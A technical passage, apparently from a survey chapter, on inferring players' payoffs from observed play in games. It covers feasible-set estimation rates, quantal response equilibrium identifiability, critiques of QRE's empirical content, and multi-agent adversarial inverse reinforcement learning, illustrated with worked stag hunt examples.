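In practice, analysts see actions and have to estimate the policies from them. In *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) work out how many observations are needed to estimate the feasible set in a one-shot game with two players, $n$ actions each and payoffs between −1 and 1. They measure error by the Hausdorff distance between the true feasible set and the estimated one, which is the furthest that any payoff table in either set lies from the nearest table in the other. The distance between two tables is the largest difference in any entry.

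If the players are at an exact equilibrium, no amount of data is enough in general to determine which rewards are feasible. Suppose player 2 always hunts stag. If player 1 also always hunts stag, her payoffs must satisfy $R_1(S,S)\ge R_1(H,S)$. If she hunts hare once in a million rounds, she must be exactly indifferent, so $R_1(S,S)=R_1(H,S)$. A reward table that gives her 1 for joining the stag hunt and −1 for hunting hare is feasible in the first case but a distance of 1 from the nearest feasible table in the second. An analyst who has seen a thousand rounds of stag can't tell the cases apart, and can rule out the second only by assuming that such rare actions never happen. Watching for longer doesn't remove the need for such an assumption, because player 1 could still be hunting hare too rarely for the analyst to have seen it.

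Freihaut and Ramponi's bound avoids this problem because they assume a pure equilibrium. If the analyst knows that the players never randomise, one observation in a state reveals what they do there.

The problem also becomes solvable if the players take each action either never or with at least some known probability $\pi_{\min}$. To be within $\epsilon$ of the true set with probability at least $1-\delta$, the number of observations then has to be of the order of

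$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\log\big(1/(1-\pi_{\min})\big)}+\frac{n+\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

The term with $\pi_{\min}$ reflects the number of rounds needed to find out which actions the players use at all. For example, an action with a probability of 1% has a 5% chance of not appearing in 298 rounds. The other term reflects the number of rounds needed to estimate the frequencies accurately enough. Barbara and colleagues show that a simple procedure achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. It computes the observed frequencies and returns every payoff table for which they are an equilibrium. These tables are the solutions to a set of linear inequalities.

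Allowing approximate equilibria removes the sudden jump. In an $\alpha$-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than $\alpha$ by deviating. Suppose again that player 2 always hunts stag and player 1 hunts hare with probability $\pi$. By always hunting stag she would gain $\pi\,[R_1(S,S)-R_1(H,S)]$, so her payoffs only have to satisfy

$$R_1(S,S)-R_1(H,S)\ \le\ \frac{\alpha}{\pi}.$$

If $\alpha=0.01$ and a player chooses hare once in a thousand rounds, the limit on the difference between the two payoffs is 10. That difference can't exceed 2 anyway, so the occasional hare adds no constraint and an analyst can treat it as a slip.

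The price is a factor of $1/\alpha$. The number of observations is now of the order of

$$\frac{n+\log(1/\delta)}{\alpha\,\epsilon^2},$$

at least when $\epsilon$ is small. To see why a small $\alpha$ makes the problem harder, take $\alpha=0.1$. If player 1 hunts hare 5% of the time, the limit on the difference is 2, which is no limit at all. If she hunts hare 6.5% of the time, the limit falls to about 1.54. The analyst has to tell these two frequencies apart, and with a smaller $\alpha$ the critical frequencies become smaller too, so she has to wait longer to see enough of the relevant actions.

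A direct analysis would give the worse factor $1/\alpha^2$. Barbara and colleagues improve it by using the bound of $\alpha$ on total regret, which means players can only rarely take actions that are much worse than the best one. The estimation errors that matter most therefore come from rare actions, whose observed frequencies vary less in absolute terms than those of common actions. The same rates hold for zero-sum games.

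They also suggest that, when players are at an exact equilibrium, the analyst choose some positive $\alpha$ and estimate the larger set of payoffs under which the observed play is an $\alpha$-equilibrium. This set always contains the true payoffs, and she can learn it from finite data. But its larger size makes the original ambiguity worse. If both players always hunt stag, even a perfect estimate of either set leaves half of each player's payoffs unconstrained.

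Freihaut and Ramponi address the ambiguity by modelling each agent as receiving a bonus for the entropy of its own policy, which leads to a quantal response equilibrium. Every agent then takes every action with positive probability, so every part of the payoff table affects what the others do. If an agent takes one action less often than another, this is evidence that the action is worse for it, whereas in an exact Nash equilibrium the two would have equal expected payoffs. They also argue that the equilibrium becomes unique, so the analyst no longer has to ask which one the agents chose, but this is guaranteed only when choices are noisy enough.

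## Inference from quantal response equilibrium

With the entropy bonus that Freihaut and Ramponi recommend, a player's action frequencies measure differences in payoff. But whether the bonus also makes the equilibrium unique depends on the game and on $\lambda$.

### From inequalities to equations

In a one-shot game, the logistic choice rule gives, for any two actions $a$ and $b$ of player $i$,

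$$\log\frac{\pi_i(a)}{\pi_i(b)}=\lambda\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i})\,\big[R_i(a,a_{-i})-R_i(b,a_{-i})\big].$$

In a quantal response equilibrium, each player follows the single-agent rule with payoffs averaged over the other players' actions. The analyst observes how the others play, so if she knows $\lambda$, the only unknowns are the rewards, which enter linearly. She can solve for them without computing an equilibrium.

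Take the stag hunt with $\lambda=1$. (The stag hunt numbers in this section are original calculations and don't come from the papers discussed.) If both players hunt stag with probability $p$, stag is worth $3p-2$ more than hare, so equilibrium requires

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=3p-2,$$

and the only solution is $p\approx0.196$. Now suppose the analyst sees both players hunt stag 19.6% of the time and wants player 1's payoffs. Let $d_S=R_1(S,S)-R_1(H,S)$ be what player 1 gains by choosing stag over hare when her partner hunts stag, and $d_H=R_1(S,H)-R_1(H,H)$ what she gains when he hunts hare. The choice rule gives

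$$0.196\,d_S+0.804\,d_H=-1.41.$$

The true values, 1 and −2, satisfy this equation. The zero reward doesn't, because a player who gets nothing either way would hunt stag half the time. Doubling all the payoffs doesn't work either, since it would double the left side. The equation from the mixed Nash equilibrium fixed only the ratio of the two incentives, and the zero reward satisfied it.

### Counting what stays free

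A player with $m$ actions facing an opponent with $n$ actions has $mn$ payoffs, and the choice rule gives $m-1$ independent equations. That leaves

$$mn-(m-1)=n+(m-1)(n-1)$$

free dimensions. The first $n$, which add a function of the opponent's action to the player's payoffs, are harmless for predicting one-shot play. The other $(m-1)(n-1)$ do affect her choices once the opponent plays differently.

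The stag hunt has four payoffs, but equilibrium play gives only one equation, which leaves three free dimensions. Two of them don't affect the players' incentives, and the third is the trade-off between $d_S$ and $d_H$. Suppose hare is better by 1.41 whatever the partner does, so that $d_S = d_H = -1.41$. The equation still holds, and at $\lambda=1$ the players hunt stag 19.6% of the time, exactly as in the true game, but neither has any reason to coordinate. The table shows how often player 1 would hunt stag in each game if her partner were replaced by someone who hunts stag at a different rate.

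| How often the new partner hunts stag | True game | Impostor |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 12% | 20% |
| 20% of the time | 20% | 20% |
| Half the time | 38% | 20% |
| Always | 73% | 20% |

More observations of the original pair wouldn't help, because both games predict the same frequencies there. (Watching player 1 with a second partner who behaves differently would supply a second equation.)

The payoffs in situations that rarely arise are the hardest to infer. Player 1 meets a stag hunter only a fifth of the time, so an error in the estimate of $d_H$ produces an error four times as large in the estimate of $d_S$. An analyst who believed that $d_H$ was −1.75 instead of −2 would infer that $d_S$ was about 0 instead of 1, and conclude that player 1 doesn't care which animal she hunts when her partner hunts stag.

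With more players, the harmful dimensions soon outnumber all the others. In the routing game with seven drivers and four routes, the other six drivers have 4,096 joint actions, so each driver has 16,384 payoffs. Her choices give only three equations, which leaves 4,096 harmless dimensions and 12,285 harmful ones. Under an exact equilibrium in which each driver sticks to a single route, her choices constrained only four payoffs. Under quantal response equilibrium, all 16,384 enter the equations, but only through four averages, one for each route.

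### More than one equilibrium

Zero-sum games do have a unique quantal response equilibrium. With an entropy bonus for each player, player 1 chooses a mixed strategy $\mu$ to maximise, and player 2 a mixed strategy $\nu$ to minimise,

$$\mu^\top Q\nu+\frac1\lambda H(\mu)-\frac1\lambda H(\nu),$$

where $Q$ is the table of player 1's payoffs and $H$ is entropy. This is still a zero-sum game, and in such games the players can swap strategies between equilibria. If there were two equilibria with different strategies for player 1, both strategies would be best replies to the same strategy of player 2. But the entropy term is strictly concave, so she has only one best reply.

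Outside zero-sum games, the equilibrium is also unique when $\lambda$ is low enough. In the stag hunt, a player's probability of hunting stag changes by at most $3\lambda/4$ times the change in her partner's probability. When $\lambda$ is below 4/3, each player's response is therefore smaller than the change that caused it, and repeated responses shrink towards a single point. The equilibrium in fact stays unique until $\lambda$ reaches about 3.11, where two more appear. At $\lambda=4$ there are three:

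| Probability of stag | Nash equilibrium it approaches as $\lambda$ grows |
|---|---|
| 0.0003 | Both always hunt hare |
| 0.765 | Both hunt stag two times in three |
| 0.976 | Both always hunt stag |

An entropy bonus does not guarantee a unique equilibrium in general-sum games, contrary to Freihaut and Ramponi's claim. It gives each player a unique best reply to the others' strategies, but there can still be several combinations of strategies in which every player is best replying to the others. In a stag hunt, for example, players can still coordinate on either stag or hare when there is a little noise.

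Multiple equilibria are a problem for methods that fit rewards by maximum likelihood. These methods usually propose rewards, compute the equilibrium they imply, and calculate the probability of the data under that equilibrium. If there are three equilibria, the rewards alone don't determine a likelihood. Suppose the players have $\lambda=4$ and hunt stag 97.6% of the time. The analyst tries the true payoffs, but her solver returns the equilibrium in which both players almost always hunt hare. The average log-loss is then 7.8, compared with 0.11 under the right equilibrium and 0.69 for a coin toss, so she would reject the true payoffs in favour of almost any alternative.

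Solving the linear equations avoids this problem, because they hold at whichever equilibrium the players have reached. It does require that all the data come from the same equilibrium. Suppose half the pairs in a data set play the stag equilibrium and half the hare equilibrium. The pooled frequency of stag is 48.8%, and putting that into the choice rule gives

$$0.488\,d_S+0.512\,d_H=-0.012.$$

With the true payoffs, the left side is −0.54. The analyst would exclude the true game and accept one in which the players are almost indifferent. She could catch the mistake by looking at joint actions. Both players hunt stag in 48% of the pooled rounds, but they would do so in only 24% if they chose independently at the pooled frequency.

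Even an analyst who knows the rewards and $\lambda$ exactly can't always predict play in a new game. Suppose the players are at the stag equilibrium with $\lambda=4$, and the payoff for hunting hare against a stag hunter rises from 3 to 3.1. An equilibrium with 95.7% stag still exists, and it seems a sensible prediction because it is close to what the players were doing. If the payoff rises to 3.2, that equilibrium disappears, and in the only one left each player hunts stag about three times in ten thousand rounds. If the payoff later returns to 3, the game has its original three equilibria again, but players used to hunting hare have little reason to try stag. They would then keep hunting hare, even though the rewards and $\lambda$ are the same as when they hunted stag.

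### Zero-sum games with a known λ

Zero-sum games remove the problem of multiple equilibria, so the remaining question is how much of the payoff table the choices determine. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, study it on the assumption that the analyst knows $\lambda$. Taking each player's first action as a reference, they write

$$\sum_b\nu(b)\,[Q(a,b)-Q(1,b)]=\frac1\lambda\log\frac{\mu(a)}{\mu(1)},$$

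$$\sum_a\mu(a)\,[Q(a,b)-Q(a,1)]=-\frac1\lambda\log\frac{\nu(b)}{\nu(1)}.$$

Both players' choices now provide information about the same table, so there are $m+n-2$ equations for $mn$ payoffs. But a zero-sum game also has fewer harmless changes. Adding a function of player 2's action to player 1's payoffs would subtract it from player 2's and change his choices, so only adding a constant to the whole table is harmless. That leaves $mn-(m+n-2)-1=(m-1)(n-1)$ harmful dimensions, as many as for one player in a general game.

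For example, in matching pennies, player 1 wins if their coins show the same side and player 2 wins if they differ. Both players choose each side half the time at every $\lambda$. An analyst who sees this can't tell whether the stakes are a penny or a thousand pounds, or even which player wants the coins to match.

Liao and colleagues address this by assuming that payoffs are linear in $d$ known features, $Q(a,b)=\phi(a,b)\cdot\theta$, which turns the equations into a linear system for the $d$ weights in $\theta$. Each row of the system's matrix contains the change in average features when one player switches from the reference action to another, with the opponent playing as observed. They prove that the weights are unique if and only if this matrix has rank $d$, so there must be at least as many equations as weights.

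The rank also depends on how the players behave, so having enough equations isn't sufficient. In matching pennies, a natural choice is a single feature equal to 1 when the coins match and −1 when they differ, which gives two equations for one weight. But the opponent shows each side equally often, so switching sides doesn't change the average feature, and both rows are zero.

When the condition holds, estimation takes two steps. The analyst replaces $\mu$ and $\nu$ with the observed frequencies and then finds the weights by least squares. Liao and colleagues prove that the squared error in the payoff table shrinks in proportion to

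$$\frac{m^2+n^2+(m+n)\log(1/\delta)}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of observations and $\delta$ the allowed probability of failure. Halving the error takes four times as much data.

The estimation error also depends on how often the rarest action is played, which this rate does not show. The equations contain logarithms of action frequencies, and these are very unreliable for actions that hardly ever occur. The method needs players' mistakes to measure payoffs, and mistakes become rarer as $\lambda$ increases, so it works worst for players who are closest to rational. In the hare equilibrium of the stag hunt, a given player hunts stag about three times in 10,000 rounds at $\lambda=4$, but only about once in nine million at $\lambda=8$.

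When the rank condition fails, Liao and colleagues estimate a set of weight vectors instead of a single one. They keep every $\theta$ that satisfies the estimated equations with squared error at most $\kappa$, which they shrink in proportion to $1/N$. They also cap the length of $\theta$, because the set would otherwise be unbounded. With high probability, the estimated set contains every feasible $\theta$ within the cap, and its distance from the true feasible set falls as $N^{-1/2}$.

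They suggest choosing the solution with the smallest norm if the analyst needs a single answer. This is the most probable reward under a Gaussian prior centred on zero, with independent weights of equal variance. Applying the same rule to player 1's four payoffs in the stag hunt, after observing 19.6% stag, gives $d_S\approx-0.40$ and $d_H\approx-1.66$. These values predict that she would hunt stag 40% of the time with a partner who always does, compared with 73% in the true game. This is closer than the impostor's 20%, but it still wrongly implies that she prefers hare in the one situation where she prefers stag.

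### Several steps

In a Markov game, the log-odds in each state determine differences in $Q$, as they do for a single agent. Liao and colleagues work with a fixed number of steps and assume that rewards, transition probabilities and $Q$ are all linear in the same features. At each step, they stack the equations from all the states and solve for the weights of $Q$. They then calculate the value of each state from $Q$ and the observed policies, estimate the transitions from the data, and subtract the expected value of the next state:

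$$r_h(s,a,b)=Q_h(s,a,b)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_{h+1}(s')\mid s,a,b].$$

They state that the reward at a step is unique if and only if the rank condition holds at that step and every later one. But their other assumptions imply that the condition never holds. Transition probabilities sum to one, so if they are linear in the features, some linear combination of the features equals 1 for every state and pair of actions. The equations contain only differences between actions, so this combination cancels out of all of them, and the rank is at most $d-1$. This matters little, because the undetermined dimension only adds a constant to all the rewards at a given step.

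Adding a function of the state to $Q$ changes the reward by a potential-based shaping term but leaves the log-odds unchanged, so the players' behaviour cannot rule out shaping. The rank condition holds only if no combination of features depends on the state alone. If this method gives a unique reward, the analyst has therefore excluded shaping through her choice of features.

The main guarantee requires the players to visit every state with some minimum probability at every step. To relax this requirement, Liao and colleagues also fit logistic policies that share parameters across states, so the estimates for rare states also draw on data from common ones. The guarantee then covers the average error over the states the players visit. It places little limit on the error in a state they almost never reach, such as the second valley in the two-valley stag hunt above.

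### Right play, wrong payoffs

Liao and colleagues' experiments show how well the wrong rewards can predict the players' choices. They simulated one-shot games with $\lambda=0.5$ and between a thousand and a million observations, repeating each experiment 100 times. In the first game, the players had four and six actions and the payoffs had two features, which gave eight equations for two unknowns. The estimated weights, payoffs and equilibrium converged to their true values at about the predicted rate.

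In the second game, each player had six actions and there were six features. The ten equations could determine the six weights only if at least six of the equations were independent, and in this game fewer than six were. The estimated weights and payoffs didn't converge to the true ones however much data there was, but the equilibrium computed from those payoffs still converged to the true equilibrium.

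The same pattern appeared in a Markov game with four states, five actions per player and six steps. The table gives the average errors in the rewards and in the policies they imply.

| Sample size | Reward error | Policy error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.46 | 0.0071 |
| 20,000 | 1.90 | 0.0051 |
| 50,000 | 1.56 | 0.0033 |
| 100,000 | 1.44 | 0.0024 |

With ten times as much data, an error that shrinks as $N^{-1/2}$ should fall by a factor of 3.2. The policy error fell by a factor of 2.9, but the reward error fell by a factor of only 1.7.

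Liao and colleagues take the accurate policies as evidence that the recovered payoffs are a valid explanation of the behaviour. In the stag hunt, the impostor game passes this test perfectly, because any payoffs that satisfy the equations yield accurate policies for the game that produced the data. None of these experiments changed the game or replaced a player, which would have been necessary to test whether the payoffs are useful for anything else.

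### When λ is unknown

In practice the analyst doesn't know how sharply people choose. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) extends the method to zero-sum games in which both players share an unknown $\lambda$. (The paper uses the temperature, $1/\lambda$.) As with a single agent, play depends only on the product $\lambda\theta$, so careful players in a game with low stakes can behave exactly like careless players in a game with high stakes.

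To separate the temperature $\lambda$ from the weights $\theta$, they assume that the length of $\theta$ is known, and by convention set it to 1. They prove that the data then determine both unknowns if and only if the matrix has full rank and at least one player doesn't choose uniformly. The estimator solves the equations for $\lambda\theta$ by least squares, then takes the length of the resulting vector as the estimate of $\lambda$ and its direction as the estimate of $\theta$. Both errors shrink as $N^{-1/2}$. In simulations with ten actions per player and five features, the fitted exponents of $N$ were −0.49 for the weights and −0.48 for the temperature.

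They compared this estimator with Liao and colleagues' method, which they ran with either the true $\lambda$ of 0.5 or a wrong one. Each figure is an average over 50 trials with 10,000 observations.

| Method | Value of λ assumed | Error in θ |
|---|---|---|
| Length of θ known | None | 0.124 |
| λ known | 0.5 (correct) | 0.140 |
| λ wrong | 1 | 0.503 |
| λ wrong | 0.25 | 1.045 |

Virk and colleagues conclude that their method, which isn't given $\lambda$, does as well as one that is. But their method is given the length of $\theta$, which the other methods in the table don't receive. The large errors also follow almost directly from the set-up. If the true weight vector has length 1, doubling $\lambda$ halves the estimated weights and gives an error of 0.5, while halving $\lambda$ doubles them and gives an error of 1.

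In a robustness test, they gave the estimator wrong lengths, from a tenth of the true length to ten times it. The estimated direction stayed accurate, but the estimated temperature was wrong by the same factor as the length. The choices therefore determine the relative importance of the features, while the scale depends on the length the analyst assumes.

To predict how the same players with the same $\lambda$ will play a new game with the same features, the analyst needs only the product $\lambda\theta$. She also needs the scale of $\theta$ if the new game contains something whose value she knows in absolute terms. Suppose someone offers player 1 a bonus of 3 for hunting stag, while player 1's partner continues to hunt stag 19.6% of the time. With $\lambda=1$ and the true payoffs, player 1 would hunt stag 83% of the time. With $\lambda=0.5$ and payoffs twice as large, which fit player 1's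 earlier behaviour equally well, the figure would be 52%. It would be better to fix the scale by including a reward of known size in the original game, such as a payment in money.

The method also extends to Markov games, where its guarantee assumes that the dynamics are known. In simulations with eight states, estimating the dynamics from the same data barely changed the reward error.

People may also differ in how sharply they choose. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, in *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, model players whose responsiveness to payoffs varies, and who may also underestimate how responsive others are. Ignoring such differences can distort the inferred rewards considerably. For example, suppose half of a population of stag hunters choose at random, the rest have $\lambda=4$, and everyone knows this. In equilibrium they hunt stag about 25% of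 the time overall, and the expected payoff from hare is 1.24 higher. An analyst who knows the average $\lambda$ is 2, and assumes everyone has that value, would infer a difference of only 0.54.

### Can quantal response fit anything?

All these equations depend on the logistic rule. That rule follows if a player adds a random error to the expected payoff of each action and takes the action with the highest total, where the errors are drawn independently from the extreme-value distribution. Economists have used the resulting model, often successfully, to explain why people depart from Nash equilibrium in laboratory games.

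Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2008), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, asked how much of this success depends on the distribution of the errors. They proved that, for any one-shot game and any frequencies in which players use every action, some distribution of mean-zero errors makes those frequencies a quantal response equilibrium. This holds even if the errors for different actions must be independent, or if they must be identically distributed, but requiring both rules out some frequencies.

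In the stag hunt, a suitable choice of error distribution can explain behavior that no logistic rule can. Suppose both players hunt stag 60% of the time, and hare then has the higher expected payoff by 0.2. The players are usually choosing the worse action, which rules out a logistic rule. Now suppose each player's error for stag is +0.4 with probability 0.6 and −0.6 with probability 0.4, with no error for hare. The average error is zero, but stag looks better whenever the error is positive, so each player hunts stag 60% of the time.

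Haile and colleagues point out that if knowing people's payoffs places no limits on how they might play, then seeing how they play in one game reveals nothing about their payoffs. This is worse than the ambiguity of Nash equilibrium, where seeing both players always hunt stag at least showed that each weakly prefers stag when the other hunts it.

The logistic rule limits behaviour when the payoffs are known, but perhaps not by much in small games. In the stag hunt, if both players hunt stag equally often, each frequency can be fitted by some value of $\lambda$, except those between a half and two thirds. Haile and colleagues warn that the rule may restrict behaviour only slightly in symmetric games with two actions, although it can be very restrictive in games with more actions.

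The problem is more serious when the payoffs are unknown. If each cell of the table has its own payoff, the choice equations have a solution for any set of frequencies, so a perfect fit in one game is no evidence that people choose by a logistic rule. If the payoffs are instead determined by fewer features than there are equations, the equations may have no solution, so the analyst can test the model. But a bad fit could mean that either the logistic rule or the choice of features is wrong.

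### The economists' reply

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, replied to an earlier draft of the paper by Haile and colleagues. They agreed that arbitrary errors can explain anything, and argued for restricting choice probabilities directly. In a regular quantal response equilibrium, players take every action with positive probability, and these probabilities change smoothly with expected payoffs. Raising the expected payoff of one action, with the others held fixed, makes players choose it more often. Within a game, players also choose actions with higher expected payoffs more often than actions with lower ones. The logistic rule and many others have all these properties. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey also prove that the properties hold whenever the joint distribution of the errors treats all actions alike and satisfies some technical conditions.

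They tested how restrictive these axioms are on a version of matching pennies in which the first player, Row, wins 9 instead of 1 when the outcome is "up" and "left". The axioms require Row to choose "up" at least half the time and the other player to choose "left" between one sixth and one half of the time. Only one sixth of all possible pairs of frequencies satisfy both conditions. For any given response functions, the game has only one regular equilibrium. In that equilibrium, Row chooses "up" more often when Row's prize is raised, as laboratory subjects do, whereas Nash equilibrium predicts no change in Row's behaviour.

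In the stag hunt, the axioms require that either both players hunt stag at most half the time or both do so at least two thirds of the time. About 36% of all pairs of frequencies meet this condition. It rules out the construction that explained a 60% frequency of stag.

This reply protects quantal response equilibrium as a theory of behaviour in games with known payoffs, but gives much less help to someone trying to infer them. If the analyst accepts only these axioms, seeing players hunt stag 19.6% of the time tells her that

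$$0.196\,d_S+0.804\,d_H<0.$$

The axioms again give an inequality instead of an equation. They establish that hare is better on average, but the figure of 1.41 came from the logistic rule.

Even the axioms could fail for ordinary reasons. Goeree and colleagues give an example with three options worth 1, 2 and 3 on average, where the errors for the first option vary far more than those for the other two. People would then choose the first option more often than the second, because the first is occasionally the best by a wide margin. Goeree and colleagues know of no systematic evidence that people behave like this.

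Comparing related games provides a stronger test, provided that the distribution of errors stays the same. Haile and colleagues derive several predictions of this kind. For example, rank a player's actions by how much their expected payoffs rose between two games. The player must then choose the top-ranked action at least as often as before, and likewise the top two taken together, and so on down the list. Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2019), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, developed a test that doesn't assume any particular error distribution and applied it to laboratory data. With two games, the condition behind it reduces to

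$$\sum_a(\pi'(a)-\pi(a))\,(u'(a)-u(a))\ge0,$$

where $u$ and $u'$ are the expected payoffs of each action in the two games and $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are the choice probabilities. Choices must shift, on the whole, towards the actions that improved.

To carry inferred rewards into a new game, an analyst must also assume that errors stay the same, and the evidence for this assumption is mixed. Haile and colleagues report that experimenters usually estimate a new $\lambda$ for each version of a game. One study of the "traveller's dilemma" explained behaviour across treatments with a single error distribution. A study of auctions formally rejected a fixed distribution, and another study found that one predicted poorly across games. Other experiments found that the best-fitting distribution changed as players gained experience. In the stag hunt, if $\lambda$ rose from 1 to 2, player 1 would hunt stag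 with a reliable partner 88% of the time instead of 73%, although her payoffs were the same.

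## Multi-agent adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

The methods described so far work with a table of payoffs or a short list of features, and most of them require the agents' policies in every state. If the state includes continuous positions and speeds, it is impossible to list the states or estimate a policy in each one. Yu and colleagues developed multi-agent adversarial inverse reinforcement learning for such games. It represents each agent's reward with a neural network and fits the networks by approximate maximum likelihood.

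Maximum likelihood requires a formula for the probability of the recorded actions under any candidate rewards. Nash equilibrium assumes that agents make no mistakes, so it can't account for suboptimal actions in the recordings. Quantal response equilibrium allows mistakes, but it defines the agents' policies only as a solution to simultaneous equations. The analyst would have to solve the whole game again after every small change to the reward networks, and might find a different equilibrium from the one the agents played.

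### Taking turns to respond

Yu and colleagues replace the simultaneous equations with a procedure. In a one-shot game, the agents start from arbitrary actions and take turns. On its turn, agent $i$ looks at the others' current actions and draws a new action for itself with probability

$$P_i(a_i\mid a_{-i})=\frac{\exp(\lambda\,r_i(a_i,a_{-i}))}{\sum_{a_i'}\exp(\lambda\,r_i(a_i',a_{-i}))}.$$

The exponent here contains the agent's payoff against the others' current actions, whereas under quantal response it contains the average payoff over everything they might do. The next joint action depends only on the current one, so the sequence of joint actions is a Markov chain. Every action always has some chance of being drawn, so the chain can reach any joint action from any other, and the joint actions settle into fixed long-run frequencies that don't depend on the starting point. This stationary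 distribution is the logistic stochastic best response equilibrium, or LSBRE.

In the stag hunt with $\lambda=1$, a player whose partner is hunting stag chooses stag with probability $e^4/(e^4+e^3)\approx0.73$. If the partner is hunting hare, the probability is $e^0/(e^0+e^2)\approx0.12$. The long-run frequencies are

$$p_{SS}\approx0.22,\qquad p_{HH}\approx0.61,\qquad p_{SH}=p_{HS}\approx0.08.$$

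(The stag hunt and matching pennies calculations in this section are original and, apart from one two-day example, cover only one-shot games.) In the stag hunt, the players choose the same action 83% of the time, compared with 68% in the quantal response equilibrium, where each independently hunts stag with probability 0.196.

For a fixed order of turns, the LSBRE is unique at every $\lambda$, so each set of rewards implies exactly one distribution. The drawback is that this distribution can be a poor fit for other plausible patterns of play. Under the LSBRE at $\lambda=4$, both players hunt hare 98% of the time and both hunt stag 2% of the time. Quantal response equilibrium has three solutions at that $\lambda$, and in one of them each player hunts stag 97.6% of the time. Two hunters who have learned to trust each other could plausibly play that way for years, but such a record is extremely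 unlikely under the LSBRE.

### Extending it backwards through time

For a game with $T$ steps, Yu and colleagues define one Markov chain for each step and work backwards. At the last step the agents respond to rewards alone. At an earlier step $t$, they respond to

$$Q_i^t(s,a)=r_i(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[H_i^{t+1}(s')+\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi^{t+1}}\,Q_i^{t+1}(s',a')\Big],$$

where $\pi^{t+1}$ is the stationary distribution for the next step and $H_i^{t+1}$ is the entropy of agent $i$'s next action, given what the others do. (The proof in the paper's appendix adds this entropy to a value that already includes it, which appears to be a slip.)

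The two hunters play a second day only if both hunted stag on the first. On the second day they play the one-shot LSBRE, which is worth about 2.37 in payoff and 0.43 in entropy to each. Hunting stag together on the first day is therefore worth 6.80 to each, and the probability that both hunt stag that day rises from 22% to 83%.

Yu and colleagues also prove that if the other agents' behaviour stays fixed, each agent's conditional policy solves a single-agent maximum-entropy problem in which the agent sees the others' current actions before choosing its own. They can therefore reuse the single-agent methods.

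### Pseudolikelihood in place of likelihood

The stationary distribution usually has no closed formula, so the analyst still can't write down the likelihood of a joint action. The conditional probabilities are easy, because they are just the softmax rule. Yu and colleagues therefore maximise the pseudolikelihood, which the statistician Julian Besag proposed in the 1970s. It scores each agent's action given what the others did in the same step, and adds up the logarithms:

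$$\sum_{m}\sum_t\sum_i\log\pi_i^t(a_i^{m,t}\mid a_{-i}^{m,t},s^{m,t}),$$

where $m$ counts the demonstrations. Their theorem states that, as the number of demonstrations grows, this objective has a stationary point that tends to the maximum of the true likelihood.

These conditionals contain much more information about rewards than the average frequencies do. With unlimited data from the LSBRE of the stag hunt, player 1's gains from choosing stag over hare, against a stag hunter and a hare hunter, come out as

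$$d_S=\log\frac{p_{SS}}{p_{HS}}=1,\qquad d_H=\log\frac{p_{SH}}{p_{HH}}=-2,$$

which are her true incentives. In general, a player with $m$ actions supplies $m-1$ equations for each action of the opponent, compared with $m-1$ in total under quantal response. Only the changes that are harmless in one-shot play stay free.

All of this depends on the players responding to each other's current actions. Suppose instead that they choose independently, each hunting stag 19.6% of the time as in the quantal response equilibrium. Player 1 then hunts stag equally often whatever her partner does, so the same estimator returns $d_S=d_H=-1.41$, which implies that the partner's action doesn't matter to her. More data only make this wrong answer more precise. This is the impostor game from the previous section, where the analyst at least knew that the true game was among the candidates, whereas this estimator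 selects the impostor and rules out the true game.

A hidden common cause produces the opposite error. Suppose neither hunter cares what the other does, but both hunt stag 80% of the time on dry days and 20% on wet days, and half the days are wet. Their choices then match 68% of the time. If the analyst didn't record the weather, the estimator attributes this to a preference for matching and assigns it a value of 0.75 for each hunter. LSBRE is therefore better suited to agents who keep adjusting to one another, such as drivers, than to agents who act separately, such as hunters who set out alone.

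The theorem also depends on a condition that its statement omits. The proof treats the conditional frequencies in the data as equal to the softmax probabilities, which is true only if the agents' conditionals are compatible, meaning that a single joint distribution has all of them as its conditionals. Yu and colleagues give agents with a shared reward as an example. The stag hunt also meets this condition, because a partner's switch from hare to stag raises each player's incentive to hunt stag by the same amount, 3.

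In competitive games the conditionals often aren't compatible. In matching pennies, for example, player 1 wants the coins to match and player 2 wants them to differ. If winning pays 1, losing pays −1, $\lambda=1$ and player 2 always moves last, the recorded coins differ in 88% of rounds. Pseudolikelihood recovers player 2's payoffs correctly, but it gives player 1 payoffs that favor differing coins too. If the order of turns is random, the coins match half the time, and the estimated payoffs show no preference for either player. Yu and colleagues cite work showing that incompatible conditionals cause little trouble when they are all estimated from one large data set, but the incentives of players in a real conflict need not be close to compatible.

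### From likelihood to a discriminator

Even the pseudolikelihood is hard to compute in a long game, because each agent's normalising constant $Z$ sums over all possible trajectories. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) avoids that sum in the single-agent case by borrowing from generative adversarial networks. In those, one network produces fake examples while another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Yu and colleagues give every agent $i$ its own policy $q_i$, which produces the fake behaviour, and its own discriminator

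$$D_i=\frac{\exp(f_i)}{\exp(f_i)+q_i(a_i\mid s)}.$$

$D_i$ is the estimated probability that an action came from the demonstrations. If an action is equally likely to come from the expert, who takes it with probability $\pi_E$, or from the learned policy, which takes it with probability $q$, then by Bayes's rule the probability that it came from the expert is $\pi_E/(\pi_E+q)$. A discriminator of this form equals that probability only if $f=\log\pi_E$, which is the advantage $Q-V$ under the soft Bellman equations (with $\lambda=1$). Training the discriminator therefore gives an estimate of how much better each action is than the agent's usual play.

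The learned policy receives $\log D_i-\log(1-D_i)$ as its reward, which simplifies to $f_i-\log q_i$. It therefore maximises $f_i$ plus an entropy bonus.

The policies $q_i$ depend on the state but not on the other agents' current actions, so together they can't reproduce the correlations in an LSBRE. In the earlier one-shot stag hunt, with demonstrations from the LSBRE and ideal discriminators that see both agents' actions, the differences in $f_1$ are correctly recovered as 1 and −2. But each learned policy responds only to its partner's average behaviour, and both settle on choosing stag 19.6% of the time. They hunt stag together in about 4% of rounds, compared with 22% in the demonstrations.

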